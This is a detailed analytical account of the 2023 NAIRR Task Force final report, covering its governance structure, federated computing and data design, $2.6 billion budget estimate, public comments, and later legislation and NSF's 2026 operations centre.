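# The NAIRR Task Force final report of 2023 and its design choices

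## The Task Force, its mandate and how it reached its plan

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a proposed national service that would give researchers and students in the United States shared access to computing power, data, software and training for work on artificial intelligence (AI). The NAIRR Task Force, a federal advisory committee with twelve seats, designed it between 2021 and 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-chaired the Task Force. It published an interim report in May 2022 and its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, on January 24, 2023. Since 2024, NSF and its partners have run a smaller version of the service, the NAIRR pilot.

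### The resource divide

Training a modern AI model takes a great deal of data and many graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out large numbers of calculations at once. The Task Force found that both were concentrated in large companies, well-funded universities and national laboratories. It gathered published estimates that training a language model with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) costs about $50,000, and that training one with 1.5 billion costs about $1.6 million. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

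The gap between industry and universities kept growing while the Task Force met. Jack Clark told a House committee that training a frontier system, one of the most capable of its day, cost $1 million to $5 million in 2020 and $50 million to $100 million in 2022 and 2023 (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2024). Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that trains such systems and supports the NAIRR, so he is well placed to know the costs but is not neutral about the remedy. In earlier testimony to a Senate committee, he cited research showing that universities ran most large-scale AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010 and that industry now runs the vast majority (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2022).

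The Task Force argued that this concentration pulls talent out of universities into a few corporations and narrows the range of people who build AI. Lynne Parker, the first co-chair from OSTP, wrote when the interim report appeared that "it matters who is doing the AI research and development", since a narrow group can produce systems that perpetuate bias. By one estimate, women earned about 20 percent of North American AI doctorates in 2020. Among US residents who earned one that year, about 7 percent were Hispanic and 2 percent Black, and the Task Force reported that these groups' share had declined since 2010.

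The doctorate figures show that the field is narrow, but not that a shortage of computing is the cause. Free GPU time does little to change who enters a doctoral programme. The Task Force partly conceded this when it suggested that agencies might also start separate programmes to bring new researchers into AI.

### What Congress asked for

Congress created the Task Force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. Under the provision, now in the U.S. Code, the Task Force had to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. Congress listed nine things the roadmap had to contain:

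1. goals for the resource, and metrics for success;
2. a plan for ownership and administration, including a responsible agency or organisation and a governance structure;
3. a model for setting strategy, making programme decisions and allocating resources;
4. the capabilities that a shared computing infrastructure needs, from curated datasets to a user portal;
5. an assessment of what keeps researchers from using high-quality government datasets, with solutions;
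6. an assessment of security requirements, with a framework for controlling access;
7. an assessment of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties requirements;
8. a plan for sustaining the resource, including through federal funding and private partnerships;
9. agency roles and milestones.

Items 2, 3 and 9 concern who runs the resource, and only item 4 deals directly with the machines. The Task Force also estimated the cost, which Congress had not asked it to do.

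The Act's definitions settled part of the design in advance. Congress defined the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students across scientific fields access to computing, located together with publicly available, AI-ready datasets, in a research environment with educational tools and user support. A plan for a supercomputer alone would not have met the mandate. The Act also defined "ownership" as responsibility for implementing, deploying and developing the resource, so an organisation could own the NAIRR without holding title to any of its computers.

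Congress ordered a full roadmap and made no exception for a negative answer on feasibility, so that question was close to a formality. The Task Force found a NAIRR "both feasible and advisable" and moved directly to the plan.

The Task Force could only make recommendations. Its members wrote in both reports that they would not carry out any of them or take part in running a future NAIRR, and the 2020 Act dissolved the Task Force 90 days after it submitted the final report. Building the NAIRR would be up to Congress and the agencies, so the members attached draft legislation that would add the NAIRR to the Act.

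### Who sat on it

The Act divided the twelve seats equally among government, higher education and private organisations, and required members to have technical expertise in AI or a related subject. The White House announced the original members in June 2021. The published lists do not sort them by group, but affiliations show the group of every member except Mark Dean, who had worked for both a company and a university. He falls among the private organisations because the other two groups are full.

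| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Government | OSTP co-chair: Lynne Parker, then Tess deBlanc-Knowles from August 2022 |
| | NSF co-chair: Erwin Gianchandani, then Manish Parashar from October 2021 |
| | Frederick Streitz, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Department of Energy) |
| | Elham Tabassi, National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Higher education | Julia Lane, New York University |
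| | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University |
| | Michael Norman, University of California, San Diego |
| | Dan Stanzione, University of Texas at Austin |
| Private organisations | Daniela Braga, Defined.ai |
| | Mark Dean, retired, formerly of IBM and the University of Tennessee |
| | Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI |
| | Andrew Moore, Google |

Parashar had briefed the Task Force as an NSF official that August, before he became co-chair. Members from outside government received travel expenses but no pay. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, provided much of the Task Force's support and employed ten of the twelve staff and contributors credited in the final report.

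The Task Force had strong computing expertise. Stanzione directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center and Moore ran AI for Google's cloud business, so both knew in detail what it would take to equip and run a shared resource. Their employers could also expect to supply such a resource. Nobody on the Task Force came from a civil rights or consumer group, but the Act required members to consult civil and disability rights organisations, and such groups took part as speakers and commenters.

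Jack Clark's connection to the Task Force was through Anthropic, which answered both public calls for comment, in September 2021 and June 2022. The 2021 response cites a paper he wrote with Jess Whittlestone on why governments should monitor AI development. Clark was not a member of the Task Force, but in spring 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce named him one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President on AI policy in general. The two bodies are easy to confuse because they have similar names and the 2020 Act created both.

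### Eleven meetings and two calls for comment

The Task Force held its first public meeting on July 28, 2021. The members discussed possible working groups and, according to the White House, heard from a National Institutes of Health programme that connects researchers with commercial cloud computing. Over the next nine months, outside speakers briefed them on governance, data, privacy and civil rights, users' needs, and ways to review research for ethical problems. By the seventh meeting, on May 20, 2022, they had heard from 39 experts. They devoted that meeting to a vote on the interim report, which contained preliminary findings and recommendations and left the detailed implementation plan for later.

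The Task Force met four more times. In July 2022 it heard international perspectives from officials and advisers from Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In September federal officials described existing government work on data and computing. The members discussed the final report in October and voted on it on January 13, 2023. By then they had consulted 65 experts. The Act allowed six months between the two reports, and the White House had originally expected the final one in November 2022, so the plan arrived about two months late.

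Alongside the meetings, OSTP and NSF issued two requests for information (RFIs), which are formal federal calls for written comments. The first ran from July 23 to October 1, 2021, a month longer than planned. The official count is 84 responses, but the table of contents of the published collection, OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2023), lists only 79. It omits six responses from individuals and includes one from the Data Foundation that is not on the final report's list.

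More than twenty of the responses came from companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle, all of which sell computing of the kind a NAIRR would need. Universities, supercomputing centres, national laboratories, trade associations and federal agencies such as NASA also responded, as did civil liberties and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Consumer Reports. Google, Lawrence Livermore and the Stanford institute that Li co-directed all sent responses, and each had one of its own people on the Task Force.

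The second RFI opened with the interim report on May 25, 2022 and closed on June 30. The Task Force reported 24 responses in one appendix of the final report and 23 in another, and the cover of OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2023) also gives 23. Both published lists contain 24 names, so 24 is the better figure. Eleven of these respondents had also answered the first RFI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the ACLU answered only the first.

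Turnout was even lower at the public listening session on June 23, 2022. Of the 74 people who registered, 48 attended and eight spoke. Three speakers were from civil society or advocacy groups, and one each was from academia, industry and government. The other two were a private citizen and a speaker in no listed category. OSTP and NSF had scheduled two hours, but the session ended after about 55 minutes.

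These numbers are good evidence that organisations with a stake in AI research knew about the plan and had a chance to shape it, but poor evidence of public support, because respondents chose themselves and many stood to gain as users or suppliers. The questions also tended to be about how to build a NAIRR. In the Federal Register (2022), OSTP and NSF asked for comment on the interim findings and "particularly on potential approaches to implement those recommendations". Responding also did not imply endorsement. The 84 responses include one from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and its partner Data & Society, who put the word "democratizing" in quotation marks when they described their submission.

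It is also hard to tell how much the comments changed the plan. Anthropic's 2022 response suggested adding draft legislation to the final report, and the final report included draft legislation, but this is only weak evidence that the response had an influence. The central aims did not change between the interim and final reports.

### The objective, the four goals and the design in outline

Those aims begin with a single objective: to strengthen and democratise AI innovation in the United States while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. "Democratise" here means opening research to people who lack the means to take part. Under the objective stand four goals:

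- **Spur innovation.** Support new methods in AI research and their translation into use.
- **Increase diversity of talent.** Lower the barriers to entry, whatever a researcher's background, institution or location.
- **Improve capacity.** Give a growing number of researchers and students the skills and resources to work with up-to-date AI.
- **Advance trustworthy AI.** Support research and training that make AI systems safer, fairer and easier to check.

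The Task Force called the goals measurable and suggested metrics for each, such as the number of startups founded by NAIRR users, the share of AI researchers from underrepresented groups, the number of people trained on the resource, and the number of tools for trustworthy AI produced with it. Most of these would rise in a growing field even without a NAIRR, so the Task Force recommended comparing results, where possible, with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

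A few terms recur throughout the plan. *Cyberinfrastructure* is the combination of computers, networks, software and expert staff that research depends on. A *federation* is a set of separately run resources that work together under common rules. A *testbed* is a controlled environment for testing AI systems in a way others can repeat. The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to serve *foundational* research, which advances AI itself; *use-inspired* research, which advances AI with a particular application in mind; and *translational* research, which carries results into practice.

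The NAIRR would be a federation in which university centres, national laboratories, companies and other *resource providers* would supply the computing, data and training. Users would reach all of it through one portal with one login. A single federal agency would house the programme, a Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set its strategy, and an independent Operating Entity would run it day to day but would not own most of the computers. The main users would be researchers, educators and students at American institutions, along with some small businesses that hold federal research grants. They would do open research in a zone called NAIRR-Open and work with legally protected data in a more tightly controlled zone called NAIRR-Secure. The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years and expected the first services about two years after the start,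 with an optional pilot to get some resources to researchers sooner.

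## Who would govern the resource

The Task Force wanted one agency to run the core of the NAIRR and several agencies to steer and fund it. It took this arrangement, called *cooperative stewardship*, from a 1999 US National Research Council study of shared laboratories for research with neutrons, strong magnetic fields and synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped accelerators that supply intense X-rays to experimental stations. In the Task Force's summary of the model, a single federal agency (the steward) designs, builds, runs and upgrades the core of the facility. Other agencies, companies and private institutions help to plan and fund the stations.

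The synchrotron model fits the NAIRR only in part. Every X-ray station at a synchrotron needs the ring to work. The NAIRR's core would be a portal and a support staff, with about 14 percent of the proposed budget. Most of the computers would belong to the partners, so a computing centre could leave the NAIRR and keep working. The NAIRR's steward would therefore have much less power over its partners than a synchrotron's steward has.

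### The chain of authority

The Steering Committee would consist of deputy or assistant secretaries from agencies with large stakes in AI research. The director of OSTP's National AI Initiative Office would chair it, with rotating co-chairs. The committee would set strategy, approve the budget and operating plan, choose the Operating Entity and the resource providers, and publish an annual progress report. The chair's office would review the membership every three years, and agencies could join or leave then.

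The Program Management Office would sit inside the lead agency and act for the committee. Its 8 to 10 federal staff would write the call for bids to run the NAIRR, manage the review, recommend a winner and supervise the contract. The Task Force wanted some of these staff, including some of the office's leaders, to come on loan from other agencies. Without those loans, one agency's employees would in practice run a programme that several agencies are supposed to direct.

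The winning bidder, the Operating Entity, would be a non-government organisation. It could be a new legal body or a consortium of universities, companies and laboratories. It would link the resource providers, write the policies for users, keep the technology current, widen participation and collect performance data. Its leaders could also allocate 5 to 10 percent of the NAIRR's resources at their discretion, for urgent needs such as research at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

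Four boards would advise the Operating Entity: a Science Advisory Board, a Technology Advisory Board, an Ethics Advisory Board and a User Committee. Each would have six to eight members serving three-year terms and would meet at least twice a year. The Operating Entity would choose the members after an open call, with input from its federal overseers. Members would therefore owe their seats to the organisation they advise, but their written advice would also go to the Program Management Office and the Steering Committee every year.

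An outside evaluator would report annually on the Operating Entity and on the NAIRR as a whole. The final report is inconsistent about who would choose the evaluator. The Program Management Office identifies and hires it in the governance chapter, but in the buildout chapter the Operating Entity identifies "its external evaluator" in coordination with the office. The second version is weaker because the Operating Entity would help choose its own reviewer.

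### How the NAIRR would buy a supercomputer

Suppose that researchers need a new machine for training large models. Under the Task Force's plan, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The Operating Entity identifies the need from usage figures and from the User Committee's requests. It works with the Steering Committee on the scope of the next funding call, which comes round every two years.
2. The Program Management Office and the Operating Entity draw up the call. The agencies on the Steering Committee supply the money.
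3. A university centre, national laboratory or company proposes a machine. Its bid has to include staff to support users.
4. The Program Management Office and the Operating Entity manage the review. The Steering Committee, or people it designates, picks the winners for their scientific and technical merit, their cost-effectiveness and their suitability for advancing and democratising AI research.
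5. One or more agencies contract with the winner for up to six years of service, on terms common to all providers.
6. The provider buys, houses and runs the machine. The Operating Entity connects it to the portal, sets its security standards and monitors the service.
7. An outside evaluator reviews the provider midway through. A provider that falls short goes on probation, and one that keeps failing leaves the NAIRR.
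8. The Operating Entity recommends when to retire the machine. From the sixth year of the programme, providers can compete again.

An agency could also skip the joint call and fund a provider alone, or give the Operating Entity money to buy cloud computing directly. Both routes would be quicker, but the Steering Committee would have less to coordinate as more agencies used them.

Steps 2 and 4 of the procedure allow a conflict of interest. A consortium that ran the NAIRR could include a university or company that also wanted to supply a machine. That member would then help write the call and manage the review, and later help supervise its competitors. The Task Force asked for "a high degree of objectivity" in the Operating Entity's workforce and for care over conflicts of interest on the advisory boards. These safeguards are weak for a process in which a single award could reach $200 million.

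### The alternatives

The simplest alternative was to give one agency full control. The Task Force granted that this would make ownership, authority and responsibility clear. It objected that the agency would probably narrow the NAIRR to its own mission and leave out researchers whom other agencies support. In the interim report, the Task Force added that agencies often face cumbersome contracting rules, which make it hard to manage such a resource with any agility. It considered four other possible managers:

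- an interagency office, which would need new legal powers to hire staff and acquire resources;
- a university, which would already have the administrative machinery for grants and would naturally focus on students and academic researchers;
- a consortium, which could act quickly but might struggle with conflicts of interest and intellectual property;
- a federally funded research and development centre, an autonomous organisation that does long-term work for the government, can have special access to government data and can report to several agencies.

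The Task Force decided that a non-government organization should manage the resource, but even its final report did not choose a legal form for that organization, leaving bidders to propose their own.

The members did not all agree on which agency should house the programme. The Task Force recommended NSF only "by majority opinion", and its explanation gives neither the vote nor the minority's reasons. The majority looked for:

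- a matching mission;
- administrative capacity;
- ties to AI researchers;
- experience of funding AI research of every kind;
- experience of building a workforce;
- a focus on equity.

It judged that NSF had all six, and that its record of funding shared computing would let it start quickly.

These criteria are reasonable for an agency that would hand daily operations to someone else, but they also suited NSF, which co-chaired the Task Force and so was not a neutral party. They leave out experience of running large computers, which would have been an obvious strength of the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories operate some of the country's biggest machines.

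The largest change from the interim report was the removal of the proposed board of governors. In May 2022 the Task Force had proposed a board that would represent several federal agencies, universities and the private sector. The NAIRR's executives would have answered to this board, which would have helped set strategy and policy. In a note to the final report of January 2023, the Task Force explained that a board and a Steering Committee together "could result in conflicting direction to the Operating Entity".

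That is a good reason to have one overseer, but it doesn't determine which one to keep. The Task Force kept the committee of federal officials, leaving universities and companies with advisory seats but no share in decisions. This fits poorly with the Task Force's own view that universities must have an important role in establishing and managing the NAIRR. In the committee's favor, public money would pay for nearly all of the NAIRR, and federal officials answer to Congress for how they spend it. A mixed board would also have included people whose employers might bid to supply the NAIRR.

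### Divided money

The design has a single overseer but splits control three ways. The Steering Committee would set strategy but have no budget of its own. NSF would fund the Operating Entity. The computers, data and training would depend on money that Congress gave separately to each participating agency.

Congress funds NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health through three different annual spending bills, so it could fund one agency's share without the others. Funding only NSF's share would give the country a portal with little to access through it, while funding only the other two agencies' shares would provide new machines with nobody to connect them.

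The Task Force relied mainly on coordination among agencies. Officials senior enough to commit their agencies would sit on the Steering Committee. Each agency would ask for NAIRR money in its annual budget request, and the agencies would combine these funds through joint funding calls with common contract terms. Agencies would also have their own reasons to pay, since they could fund resources that served their missions and include NAIRR computing time in the grants they award.

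These incentives may not be enough. Researchers at American universities could apply to use the NAIRR whether or not the agency that funded them had contributed, so an agency under budget pressure could let the others pay. No one in the governance structure could make it contribute, and it could leave at the next three-year review. The Task Force conceded that "no model is without flaws" but judged that this one would best serve research priorities across the agencies. A single agency could make firmer decisions, but it would probably serve fewer researchers.

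### From draft bill to the CREATE AI Act

The Task Force's draft legislation, the NAIRR Act, would have written most of this structure into law. It would have given the NSF director 12 months to establish the NAIRR, with a Program Management Office inside NSF and a Steering Committee under the White House office. The bill would have authorised $440 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2028.

The draft did not solve the problem of divided funding. It named one annual sum for the whole programme without splitting it among agencies. Members of the Steering Committee were "authorized to provide" resources or funding but not required to. Congress would also still have had to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

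The draft was stricter than the plan about appointments to the advisory boards. The head of the Program Management Office, a federal official, would have chosen the members from the Operating Entity's recommendations. The draft was looser about openness, because it would have exempted the boards from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires such bodies to meet in public. Instead, the office would have published the boards' members, meeting dates and a summary of their recommendations once a year.

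Congress took up the idea in a different bill, the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act. One version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 and the House Science Committee that September, as Axios (2024) reported, but it did not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new version in March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) describes it as similar to the old one apart from one new section.

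The 2025 bill keeps the main outline of the Task Force's plan. PolicySoup's summary, *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, lists a steering subcommittee under OSTP, a Program Management Office at NSF and a competitively selected, non-government Operating Entity. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0, with an amendment to make NAIRR resources interoperable. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The unanimous vote shows support in both parties, but it is weak evidence that the bill will pass, because the 2024 version also got through committee.

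### The operations centre of 2026

Without waiting for the Act, NSF invited bids in September 2025 to run a NAIRR Operations Center. A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes the award as a cooperative agreement worth $35 million over five years. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego centre, is the director of the Operations Center.

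The new centre is a small version of the Operating Entity. Its award averages $7 million a year, compared with the roughly $60 million that the Task Force proposed. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because separately funded teams from the NAIRR pilot will at first keep handling user support and requests for computing time. The centre's duties are close to those in the plan. NSF expects it to coordinate the resource providers, integrate computing, data, models and tools, run the national portal, and support and train users. It will also take over suitable functions from the pilot.

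NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out money for buying or running the computers that researchers use, and bars the centre from running competitions to select and fund resources. It also asks for the leadership team to be at a single institution as far as possible, with at most one other, which excludes the broad consortium that the Task Force would have allowed. NSF will review performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

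The ban on running competitions removes much of the conflict of interest in the original design, since the centre cannot steer new awards to its own institutions. Some conflict remains because the Texas centre leads a major NSF computing facility that will serve NAIRR users. The operations centre must submit a plan within a year for handling requests for computing time, and it could then be dividing users between its partners' machines and machines run by others.

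Michael Norman of UC San Diego and Dan Stanzione, who still directs the Texas centre, also served on the Task Force. Würthwein had briefed it in August 2021, in a session on ownership, governance and administration. The people who advised on the design and the people who will run the result therefore come from the same small community. This overlap does not show favouritism, because NSF held an open competition more than two years after the Task Force dissolved, and few American institutions have comparable experience.

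The other proposed bodies have fared unevenly:

| Body in the 2023 plan | Position under NSF's arrangements |
|---|---|
| Steering Committee | NSF's call for bids refers to one, on which partner agencies have seats |
| Program Management Office | Exists, in NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure |
| Operating Entity | Exists on a smaller scale, as the Operations Center |
| User Committee | The centre must set up a User Forum instead |
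| Science, Technology and Ethics Advisory Boards | Not required; NSF may form an advisory board |
| Outside evaluator | Not required; NSF may fund one |

Users will have more say in who represents them. The Operating Entity would have picked the members of the User Committee, whereas the User Forum will elect its own chair and board and be independent of the centre. Outside scrutiny is weaker, because NSF can decide whether to have an evaluator or an advisory board.

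NSF also has more control over the other agencies' role than the Task Force planned. In the Task Force's plan, the Steering Committee would set the NAIRR's strategy, and NSF would carry it out. In the call for bids, an agency with a seat on the committee "can provide input into the strategic direction". NSF leads the programme, houses the Program Management Office and funds the centre, with other agencies as contributing partners. In practice, this is closer to the single-agency model that the Task Force rejected, and it carries the same risk that the needs of other agencies' researchers will come second. But it also let NSF set up an operator without waiting for Congress to fund several agencies at once.

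## Federated computing and data, and the $2.6 billion estimate

Under the NAIRR Task Force's final plan, most researchers would use the NAIRR through a website, without dealing with its committees and contracts. They would log in once, search a catalogue of computers and datasets, send a job to a machine and see all their usage in one account. Experienced users could bypass the website and connect from a command line. Anyone could browse some of the catalogues without an account, including an index of datasets that notes their known problems.

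### One portal, many owners

At least 18 providers would offer resources through the portal once the NAIRR was fully running. The Operating Entity would choose a standard set of software for every provider to support, so that a researcher could, in principle, move a project from a university cluster to a commercial cloud without rebuilding it. Much of the connecting software already existed. ACCESS, an NSF programme that links research computers, had tools for shared logins and accounting. CloudBank, an NSF pilot, offered four commercial clouds through one portal.

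A single national supercomputer would age all at once and tie every user to one design, though it would be simpler to run. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force argued that nobody can reliably predict which hardware researchers will want in a few years, so the NAIRR should buy different kinds of machine in stages. The drawback is that a large training job normally has to run at one site because its chips exchange data constantly, so eighteen medium-sized computers usually can't replace one very large one.

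Giving researchers vouchers for cloud computing would avoid the need to build anything. Anthropic proposed a version of this in a 2021 comment published by OSTP and NSF. The NAIRR would start as a "centralized marketplace" where researchers with approved projects spent credits on computing from American cloud companies and could also use Department of Energy supercomputers. Vouchers would be quick to set up, but the public would own no machine after the money was spent. The Task Force adopted part of the idea by having its Operating Entity award credits and negotiate discounts with cloud companies, but researchers could also get time on machines at universities and national laboratories.

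### Why the data should sit near the computers

The 2020 Act called for computing located together with data, and there is a physical reason for this. Training datasets can run to many terabytes, and one terabyte is 8,000 gigabits. Dividing that by the network speeds in the NAIRR Task Force's interim report gives these times:

| Where the data travels | Speed (gigabits per second) | Time to move one terabyte |
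|---|---|---|
| Fast regional research network | 1 | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Network inside a computing centre | 10 to 100 | About 13 minutes to 80 seconds |
| A cluster's own file system | 400 to 1,000 | 20 to 8 seconds |

A two-hour wait is tolerable if it happens once, but the case for co-location is much stronger for the largest collections. The National Institutes of Health keeps more than 36 petabytes (36,000 terabytes) of genetic sequence data on two commercial clouds. Copying all of it over a regional research network would take about nine years.

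The Task Force proposed to store popular datasets at supercomputing centres and to buy computing from the clouds that already hold public data. As a side effect, the second method gives researchers who need a large part of the genetic collection a strong reason to rent computing from one of the two companies that store it, even if a university machine is free.

Data is also harder to prepare than to store. The Task Force had found that labeling, documenting and correcting data is hard to automate and takes many hours of expert time. It concluded that the NAIRR could not do this work itself, given the volume and variety of data. It proposed a "data commons" in which researchers would share and improve datasets in return for public recognition or preferential access to NAIRR resources.

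After the first year, the Operating Entity would have $5 million a year for data integration and curation, about 1 percent of the NAIRR's annual cost. Data providers could win separate awards, but the Task Force did not fix their share. Accenture, a consulting company, argued in its 2021 comment that data should be the top priority because the national laboratories had already made considerable progress on computing. The Task Force's plan gives more weight to computing and depends heavily on researchers doing unpaid work.

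### Capacity and capability

*Capacity* is the ability to serve many users at once, and *capability* is the ability to run the largest single jobs. To provide capability, the NAIRR Task Force wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters. The NAIRR could buy this machine or use an existing one.

The requirement is fairly loose. Google had already trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, so the target was smaller than the largest models of the day. The parameter count also does not by itself determine how powerful the machine must be, because the computation needed for training also depends on the amount of data. For the NAIRR's opening, the Task Force listed access to such a machine only as a preference.

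It set the capacity target in node-hours. A node is one computer in a cluster, here with four GPUs, and a node-hour is one hour's use of it. The opening target was 48 to 60 million node-hours, which the Task Force illustrated in two ways:

- 50,000 users could have 1,000 node-hours each, for a total of 50 million.
- 25,000 users could have 1,000 node-hours each, and up to 40 teams a year could take on a problem the size of training GPT-3.

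In the second case, ordinary users take 25 million node-hours out of a total of 50 million. That leaves 625,000 node-hours, or 2.5 million GPU-hours, for each large project. A team could use that up by running 4,000 GPUs for 26 days.

An ordinary user's share of a thousand node-hours is modest by comparison, equal to about six weeks on one four-GPU machine or a little under half a GPU running all year. Anthropic wrote in 2021 that it had several GPUs for each researcher, while several researchers in an academic laboratory sometimes shared one. The NAIRR would add to what those laboratories already had, but its average user would still be sharing a GPU.

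At full size, the NAIRR would have three times its opening capacity, enough for 150,000 users, or for 75,000 users and 120 large projects a year. The Task Force expected to reach this size near the end of the second year, but that conflicts with its purchasing schedule. The first funding round buys about a third of the final capacity, and further rounds of the same size follow every two years, so the third round would come four years after the first.

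In its 2022 comment, also published by OSTP and NSF, Anthropic proposed something larger, a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs costing roughly $4 billion for three years, with about 30 percent of the capacity for industry-scale projects. It warned that otherwise the gap between universities and companies would keep widening. As evidence of unmet demand, it cited Canada's national research computing service, which in 2022 could award only 24 percent of the GPUs researchers requested.

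The Task Force's second illustration gives half the capacity to large projects, which is more than Anthropic asked for. But it is only an illustration, and "large" means the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020. By the time of the 2022 comment, Google had trained PaLM at an estimated cost of $9 million to $23 million, compared with several million dollars for GPT-3.

### Rebuilding the budget

The NAIRR Task Force's figure of $2.6 billion has three parts:

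| Item | Cost per year | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity | $70 million in year one, then $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |
| **Total** | **$450 million, then $440 million** | **$2.65 billion** |

The exact sum is therefore $2.65 billion, which the Task Force rounded down.

The provider money would go out in three rounds of $750 million each, one every two years. Each round would pay for a cohort of at least six providers, which would serve for up to six years. From the third round on, three cohorts would be running at any time, with a new one replacing the oldest every two years, so the NAIRR would never depend entirely on old machines. Keeping the service at full size would cost about $440 million a year indefinitely, before inflation.

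No single award could exceed $200 million. The Task Force assumed that running a machine costs up to 20 percent of its purchase price each year. At that rate, six years of operations would cost 120 percent of the purchase price, so a $200 million award would provide about $90 million to buy the machine and $110 million to run it. Three awards of that size would leave $150 million of a $750 million round for everyone else. The cap spreads the money out, but it also limits the size of the NAIRR's largest new machine, unless agencies combined awards or found money elsewhere.

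The Operating Entity's budget of $60 million a year looks low by the Task Force's own standard. The Task Force cited experience that operating a complex system costs about 20 percent as much per year as the resources themselves, which would be $75 million a year for $375 million in resources.

### How many users the money would cover

The Task Force based its estimate of the provider budget on what one unnamed agency spent on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Researchers had requested more computing time than was available, so the Task Force raised the figure to what it would have cost to meet demand, just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users. That is about $53,000 per user over six years. The Task Force then allowed for growth in AI research, but did not publish a formula for getting from this rate to its $2.25 billion estimate.

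At the old rate of $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people. This rough estimate, which is not the Task Force's own, is far below the 150,000 users in the capacity target. Serving all 150,000 at that rate would take about $8 billion.

Whether 42,000 is enough depends on who counts as an AI researcher. An analysis for the Task Force found about 405,000 people at American institutions who had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but only about 14,600 who had published five or more. The budget would more than cover the second group but only about a tenth of the first, and neither group includes the many students who have not published.

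Falling prices could close some of the gap. The Task Force stated its costs in 2022 dollars and ignored both inflation and the decline in GPU prices. To serve 150,000 people with the same money, the cost per user would have to drop about 70 percent, from $53,000 to $15,000. That is plausible for someone whose work stays the same size, such as a student training small models in a course, but much less so for a group trying to keep up with industry, because models grow as computing gets cheaper. New chips also tend to cost more per hour even when they cost less per calculation, and the Task Force set its target in hours.

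A second check, against Anthropic's proposal, suggests that the capacity target is optimistic for the money. Supplying 150 million node-hours a year would take about 68,000 GPUs running continuously. That is two-thirds of the cluster Anthropic proposed, for little more than a quarter of its annual cost. Part of the difference arises because the Task Force spread the purchase over six years of use and Anthropic over three, and because the NAIRR would include some existing machines at no extra charge. But machines sometimes stand idle, and the $375 million also has to pay for data, software and training.

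### The dispute over cloud companies

The most fundamental objection came from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which urged the Task Force, in their comment on the first RFI, to recommend against building shared infrastructure at all. They argued that the AI boom depends on computing and data controlled by a few companies, and that no public body could build an independent equivalent in the short or medium term, so the NAIRR would have to license its infrastructure from those same companies. This, they said, would strengthen the companies' hold on the field in the name of democratising it, and make them harder to regulate. They wanted the money to go instead to under-represented students, research on AI's social effects and public oversight of the technology.

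They had some support from a leading advocate of the NAIRR, John Etchemendy of Stanford's AI institute. They noted that he had called building a supercomputer centre a huge mistake because it would be obsolete within a few years. He preferred commercial clouds.

The claim that no alternative existed was too strong, because national laboratories and universities already ran large computers and the Task Force built its plan around adding more. According to Anthropic's 2022 comment, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together made more than $124 billion in capital investments in 2021. That figure includes warehouses and offices, but the NAIRR's entire provider budget would equal about 0.3 percent of it. Even if the three companies received that whole budget, it would hardly change their market power.

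Dependence on cloud companies is a more serious concern than their revenue. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society pointed out that these companies supply computing power and also the tools and working environments for AI research. Researchers who learn on one company's platform, or need its goodwill to continue a project, may find it harder to leave or to criticise the company. Publicly owned machines reduce this problem but don't remove it, because universities also buy their hardware from private suppliers. Hardware makers such as NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise and cloud providers both responded to the first RFI, and a mixed federation could bring business to all of them.

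The NAIRR Task Force proposed using a mix of providers. The limit on award size, the minimum of six awards per round and a new competition every two years would make it hard for one supplier to dominate. The first set of machines would include at least one with unusual hardware, and common open-source software would make it easier to switch providers. These protections are useful, but the $200 million cap applies to each award, not to each company.

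The plan would also let companies contribute computing, data or models in exchange for access to NAIRR resources or other benefits. The Task Force listed "workforce recruitment pipelines" among these other benefits, although it had named the movement of talent from universities to a few corporations as one of the problems the NAIRR should address.

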